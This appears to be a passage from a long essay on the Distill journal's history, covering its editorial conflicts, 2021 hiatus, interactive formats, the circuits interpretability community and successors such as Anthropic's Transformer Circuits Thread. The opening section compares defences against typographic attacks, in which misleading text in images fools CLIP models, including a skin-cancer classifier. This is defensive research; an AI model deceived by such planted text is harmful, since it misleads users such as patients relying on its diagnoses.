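| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
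|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by how alike their top pictures are | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by their response to text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The newer method's lead is smaller when Dyslexify uses more data. In that setting, Dyslexify reported 68.5, 70.7 and 72.2 on the three sets, and the last of these is the best result on PAINT. On average, all the defences reduce performance on ordinary photographs only slightly. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss further by suppressing a head only when its output is larger than usual for a picture without text.

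In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin cancer, Hufe and colleagues found that misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and that their defence recovered up to 19 points. A hospital might be willing to give up the model's ability to read for that gain. But the defence protects only the model's summary of the picture, and many chatbots also take information directly from the image patches, where the text is still available. Hufe and colleagues also did not test whether an attacker who knew about the defence could get round it.

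## Why Distill stopped, and how its format affected the research

In July 2021, four months after the article on CLIP came out, Distill's editors announced that they no longer believed in the theory behind their journal. They had founded it on the idea that explanations and interactive articles were rare because they didn't count as real publications. They expected that if a peer-reviewed journal published this work, people would get academic credit for it and more of them would write it.

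By 2021, Distill's editors thought that publication in a journal made little difference to whether institutions took unusual work seriously. The more liberal institutions took it seriously wherever it appeared if it was good, and the conservative ones didn't change their minds when a journal published it. The editors also thought that what mainly held authors back was the difficulty of making interactive articles, rather than the lack of a journal. These articles take a great deal of work, and few people are good at both the science and the design. Distill told authors on its submission page that an article often took more than 100 hours.

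The editors offered no data about institutions, so their first point is an impression, though they were well placed to form one. It has some small support from a later history of the field, *Mechanistic?*, in which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) call the Circuits thread "a series of blogposts". Distill had peer review, permanent identifiers for its articles and a rule against duplicating papers published elsewhere, all partly to keep its articles from being seen as blog posts.

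### Conflicts in the editors' work

The editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and they described mentoring as the journal's largest function. On some early articles they spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams and prose, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. An editorial update, Distill (2018), gave the usual range as 20 to 80 hours per article and ended the mentoring policy. Three years later, each article still took significant work.

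Much of the advice also came too late, because authors had usually settled the foundations of an article before they submitted it. After weeks of helping an author, an editor might have to reject the article, which was hard on both of them. An editor who had reworked much of an article had arguably earned authorship, and some authors offered it, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently.

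One article shows how these roles could blur. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, describes writing a Distill article of the same name. He had to start over from scratch a couple of times, and Olah and other editors spent a lot of time teaching him, but he enjoyed the experience and recommended it. The finished article lists him and Olah as its authors, so Olah may have started as a mentor and become a co-author.

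The editors' own articles drew the harshest criticism. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018) that it was tempting to dismiss Distill as a corporate vanity journal. He counted 26 authors, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 had been Distill editors.

The figure of 12 is wrong as a count of people because it adds up six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after his article came out. Distill's home page credits 15 people with the ten articles published by then, so editors, including one future editor, made up a fifth of them. But Anderson's concern looks stronger if articles are counted, because seven of the ten name Olah or Carter. In the remaining years the share fell to six of twenty, if each thread counts as one article.

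Distill's rules barred editors from decisions about their own articles, which were handled by an acting editor, a researcher from outside the journal. But the regular editors chose the acting editor and had written the criteria, so the arrangement was less independent than it sounds. The editors defended their articles as a public good, since few other people were as keen on this kind of writing. Even so, they held back several that they thought readers would value.

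The editors blamed their burnout on these conflicts and on unsustainable standards. Paying full-time editors might have given them enough time, but the same person would still have had to both teach authors and judge their work.

### What the hiatus ended, and what it allowed

The editors stopped taking new submissions. Papers already under review and the two threads could continue, and Distill might still publish an occasional commentary. Two introductions to graph neural networks presumably came out after the hiatus notice, because they appear above it on the home page, which lists the newest work first. People with new articles could use Distill's open-source template and either publish the result themselves or send it to a venue such as VISxAI, a workshop for visual explanations of AI.

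The editors could have kept Distill going slowly, but they thought running it half-heartedly might do harm. Its reviews had become slow and much like an ordinary journal's. Distill might also be discouraging someone else from starting a better journal, and people cited it as a model for the future of publishing when its editors no longer believed in that model.

Distill's editors considered handing the journal over but decided against it, because much of its value lay in a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" that they wanted to preserve. They also wanted to make room for others, which is compatible with this decision only if the others start something new. A new journal could have no competitors, but it would lack Distill's name and readers, which were probably the hardest things to build.

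### Self-publication and peer review

The editors recommended that authors self-publish most articles. The researcher David Ha and his collaborators had already used Distill's template to publish articles on one-off websites. Such a site belongs to no single author or institution, so, like a journal, it gives people from different organizations a neutral place to publish together. The editors also imagined a "Distill Arxiv", an open archive for interactive articles, because the arXiv preprint server accepted only PDFs.

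They argued that informal review often works better than formal review. Authors who ask colleagues for comments want a quick answer, and the colleagues want to help. In journal review, the authors have the most at stake but little control, while busy reviewers have no reason to hurry and focus on whether to accept the paper.

The editors conceded that journal review can catch errors and irreproducible results, spare readers papers that aren't worth their time, and give junior researchers feedback they can't get elsewhere. It can also make research groups address one another's criticism, and double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, may make decisions fairer.

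The history of this research mostly supports the editors' view of errors. The most informative criticism of feature visualization came from experiments on people, which take far more work than a journal could ask of a reviewer. The editors wanted review to concentrate on papers that people consider important, as the 2019 discussion of adversarial examples had.

Their argument is weaker for unknown authors. Informal review depends on having colleagues who are able and willing to give good comments. Open comment pages don't fill the gap. Oderinwale (2025) points out in *Distilling Research at Scale* that most papers on alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, have no comments. Self-publication also removes double-blind review. The editors hoped to find better ways to help junior researchers and promote fairness, but the hiatus notice contains no plan for doing so. Greydanus's experience suggests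 that newcomers got something from Distill that a template can't provide.

### Separating the journal from its editors

The journal's effect on the research is hard to judge because its editors and the researchers were largely the same people. Olah is named as an author on all seven entries on Distill's list that visualize a vision network's neurons or trace its circuits. He might have done much the same work without Distill.

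Comparing the group's work before, during and after Distill helps a little in separating the journal's influence from the group's own habits. *Inceptionism* was already a heavily illustrated web article in 2015, and members of the group went on publishing long interactive articles after 2021. Habits that existed both before and after Distill probably came more from the people than from the journal, though the journal may have strengthened them.

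Most of the journal's other authors used the same format to explain other things, such as Gaussian processes or Bayesian optimization, and none of them started cataloguing neurons. The format was evidently not enough to produce this kind of research. It could still have made the research easier to do, publish or check, and the evidence for that differs from one feature of the format to another.

### Interactive diagrams

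The best-documented example of a diagram affecting its author is Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article about optimization. According to the 2018 update, Goh discovered gaps in his thinking when he built an interactive version of his mental model. He had not expected the way momentum evens out the differences between directions.

In ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the error along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.02 in a shallow direction and 0.5 in a steep one, one step leaves 98% of the error in the shallow direction and 50% in the steep one. Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the new one. Over a wide range of curvatures, each step then multiplies the error by about $\sqrt{\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.81$, about 90% of the error remains after each step in both directions. A reader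 can work this out on paper, but moving a slider for $\beta$ makes the pattern easier to see.

The case for interactive diagrams in the work on vision networks is plausible but less direct. Olah and Jermyn argue that common formats such as line plots lead researchers to reduce their results to single numbers, and that data on the scale of a neural network needs custom interfaces. They compare this to early chemists making their own glassware. The survey of InceptionV1's early layers supports their argument, since it lets readers click through the weights of 1,056 neurons, which they couldn't do in print. This required a web page but not necessarily a journal, since OpenAI Microscope did a similar job without one.

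The interactive format also let readers inspect the evidence. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened the code notebooks attached to Distill articles, about 3% of those who had viewed articles with notebooks. That is a lot of people for a research paper, and some of them may have run experiments they would never have tried otherwise. The other 97% or so had to rely on the text and diagrams, so a claim shouldn't be treated as checked just because readers were able to check it.

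Leavitt and Morcos's warning about striking pictures is relevant to Distill, which reviewed articles for communication and design as well as scientific quality. These criteria may have favoured feature visualization, which produces unusually attractive pictures and whose main evidence in 2017 was that its pictures looked better. This is plausible but not established, because the group had preferred pictures before Distill existed. Reviewers were also supposed to make sure that articles were open about their weaknesses, and *Feature Visualization* stated its main ones.

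### Long articles and small subjects

Distill had no word limit, although it warned authors that "rambling is an easy failure mode". *Curve Detectors* could therefore focus entirely on ten neurons and describe tests that a shorter paper would probably have moved to an appendix or dropped. But Greydanus estimated that a Distill article took about twice as long both to write and to review as a conference paper.

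By August 2018, when the journal had published only twelve papers, the editors had noticed that their high standards might lead authors to hold back results until the work was mature. They had no solution yet, but said they wanted more short articles on narrow topics and a way to share early results, both of which the Circuits thread provided two years later.

The thread also included unfinished puzzles, such as the stripes in *Weight Banding*. A conference might have accepted that article too, but the researchers would have had good reason to wait until they had a better explanation. This is perhaps the most convincing example of the journal influencing the research, because the editors identified a problem with their format, designed a new one to address it, and then published work that suited it. But the editors also wrote for the thread, and they could have posted the same short articles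 on a blog.

### Public code and reviews

When Distill published an article, it moved the article's files and reviews to a public GitHub repository. Readers could see how Goh's momentum article developed from early drafts and what the reviewers had asked for. Some readers sent corrections or started discussions with authors after publication. Most of the documented examples are small, such as fixing typos.

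Releasing research code had larger effects, because it let Borowski, Gorton and others test the group's claims on the same network with the same or similar tools. But releasing a software library like Lucid didn't require a journal. The public reviews were more specific to Distill, but they were least useful for the Circuits thread, where much of the outside criticism reached the authors privately.

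### Credit and a home for qualitative work

Distill's greatest strength may have been that it accepted work without a benchmark result. Greydanus wrote in 2020 that it was difficult to publish a deep learning paper without a table showing that its method beat competitors. Olah told him that Distill put questions beyond performance first "because there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss". An article on high-low frequency detectors does not improve a classifier, so a reviewer used to such tables might well question its purpose.

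Greydanus was describing his own experience, not a measured rejection rate. Papers such as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* show that researchers could publish critical work on interpretability elsewhere, though that paper tested existing methods rather than describing a few neurons in detail.

Readers did take Distill's articles seriously. By August 2018 the journal had attracted more than a million readers, and its papers averaged 23 citations, which would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to papers that get cited. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and online publishing, responded to Anderson's advice on how to be taken seriously by saying that Distill already was. The editors had hoped to provide credit that would help authors get jobs or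 grants, but citations don't show whether it did.

### No copy on arXiv

Distill wanted to be the first place an article appeared, so it considered only articles that differed substantially from formally published ones, and was wary of work that had already appeared informally. An author who posted a matching preprint on arXiv risked making the Distill version look like an accompanying blog post.

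The lack of a PDF plausibly made the articles harder to find for researchers who get their reading from arXiv. Oderinwale adds that academic search engines tend to favour PDFs from journals. But Borowski, Geirhos, Leavitt and Morcos all found Distill's work and responded to it in their own papers. The articles may have lost some readers and standing without a PDF, but there is no evidence of how large the loss was.

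### The gap between research communities

Critics sometimes describe circuits research as separate from the rest of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the most detailed account of how this came about. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were then the dominant method for interpreting vision networks.

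When the researchers turned to language models in 2021, language researchers had already been studying the insides of their own models since at least 2016. They had traced grammar to individual neurons, trained simple classifiers called probes to find out what a layer represents, and tested some of their findings by intervening in the network. They had also held a popular workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers continued this work without engaging with the people already doing it.

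Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, and joined because they thought advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. A few people in the wider AI safety community opposed publishing at all, in case the results helped people build more dangerous systems. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, for example, said one paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier work.

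The word "mechanistic" changed along with the community. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use:

| Meaning | What counts as "mechanistic" |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any study of a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the new community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

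The narrow technical meaning would exclude some of the circuits group's own work, such as a description of what activates a neuron. Tests in which the researchers edited weights and measured the result, such as those on the CoinRun agent, would fit it better.

Distill probably did little to cause this gap. The split that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe developed mainly after the hiatus, in work on models that the Circuits thread never covered, and they trace it to the newcomers' backgrounds and motives. Distill may have contributed by showing that a research group could find a large audience without going through conferences. But Distill had an editor who could bring in reviewers from outside the group. An article on language models might have gone to someone like Belinkov, who could have pointed out the earlier work before publication. Self-published work loses that step, whose value the hiatus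 notice mentions only in general terms, as the benefit of making groups engage with each other's criticism.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, is more positive, crediting the clash with encouraging both communities to re-evaluate and combine their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe also see signs of convergence. Researchers from the older community increasingly call their work mechanistic, partly because the term interests students and funders, and newcomers now submit more often to general machine learning conferences.

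### What later publications kept

The most direct successor is Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website for the company's research on language models that opened in December 2021. The researchers write there that the Distill thread inspired it and that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, they followed David Ha's example and made their own site. The hiatus clearly changed where the research appeared, but it doesn't seem to have much changed how the group liked to present it.

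The site kept the thread's mix of long articles and short early reports. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of its feed, lists more than fifty entries up to July 2026, nineteen of which are collections of brief updates. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and mentions minor points that the team would probably never write a paper about. That edition credits an editor, but the site has no counterpart to Distill's acting editors, who could reject an article by the journal's own staff.

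Anthropic has also tried a version of the expert comments that Distill's threads promised. In July 2026 it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which claims that its model Claude keeps a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and compares them to the "global workspace" in a well-known theory of consciousness. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses by invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of its researchers.

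This is the informal review that Distill's editors had recommended, and it evidently affected the article. Others reviewed it uninvited. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that the method can't provide a falsifiable test of consciousness. It also argues that the paper is too big for commentators to address promptly, and that press releases and research are becoming harder to tell apart. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* is more favourable and predicts that the method will become useful for auditing models, but its author doesn't feel qualified to judge the comparison with a global workspace.

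A prominent article from a large company can therefore attract plenty of scrutiny without a journal, as the editors had predicted. This doesn't show that other authors would get the same scrutiny. Anthropic could find leading neuroscientists willing to discuss a draft over several rounds, which a doctoral student with an interactive article usually couldn't do.

The journal's other purpose, explaining existing research well, has been harder to continue. Authors who never published in Distill still use its template, which the editors listed among their main contributions, along with mentoring, their own articles and the community around the journal. But Oderinwale wrote in April 2025 that Distill had no successor. She described its goal as clarifying existing findings, not introducing new ones, which fits many of its articles but overlooks *Feature Visualization* and the whole Circuits thread.

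She proposes making explanations modular, so that someone explaining a standard method could embed an existing interactive diagram instead of building one. Readers could comment on particular passages, a shared publisher could pay for permanent identifiers, and universities and funders could give credit for clear explanations. This is still only a proposal, and it depends on a starting collection of diagrams that somebody would have to build. Reusable parts would reduce the design work in each article, but they would save little of the time that Distill's editors spent teaching people how to explain their research.
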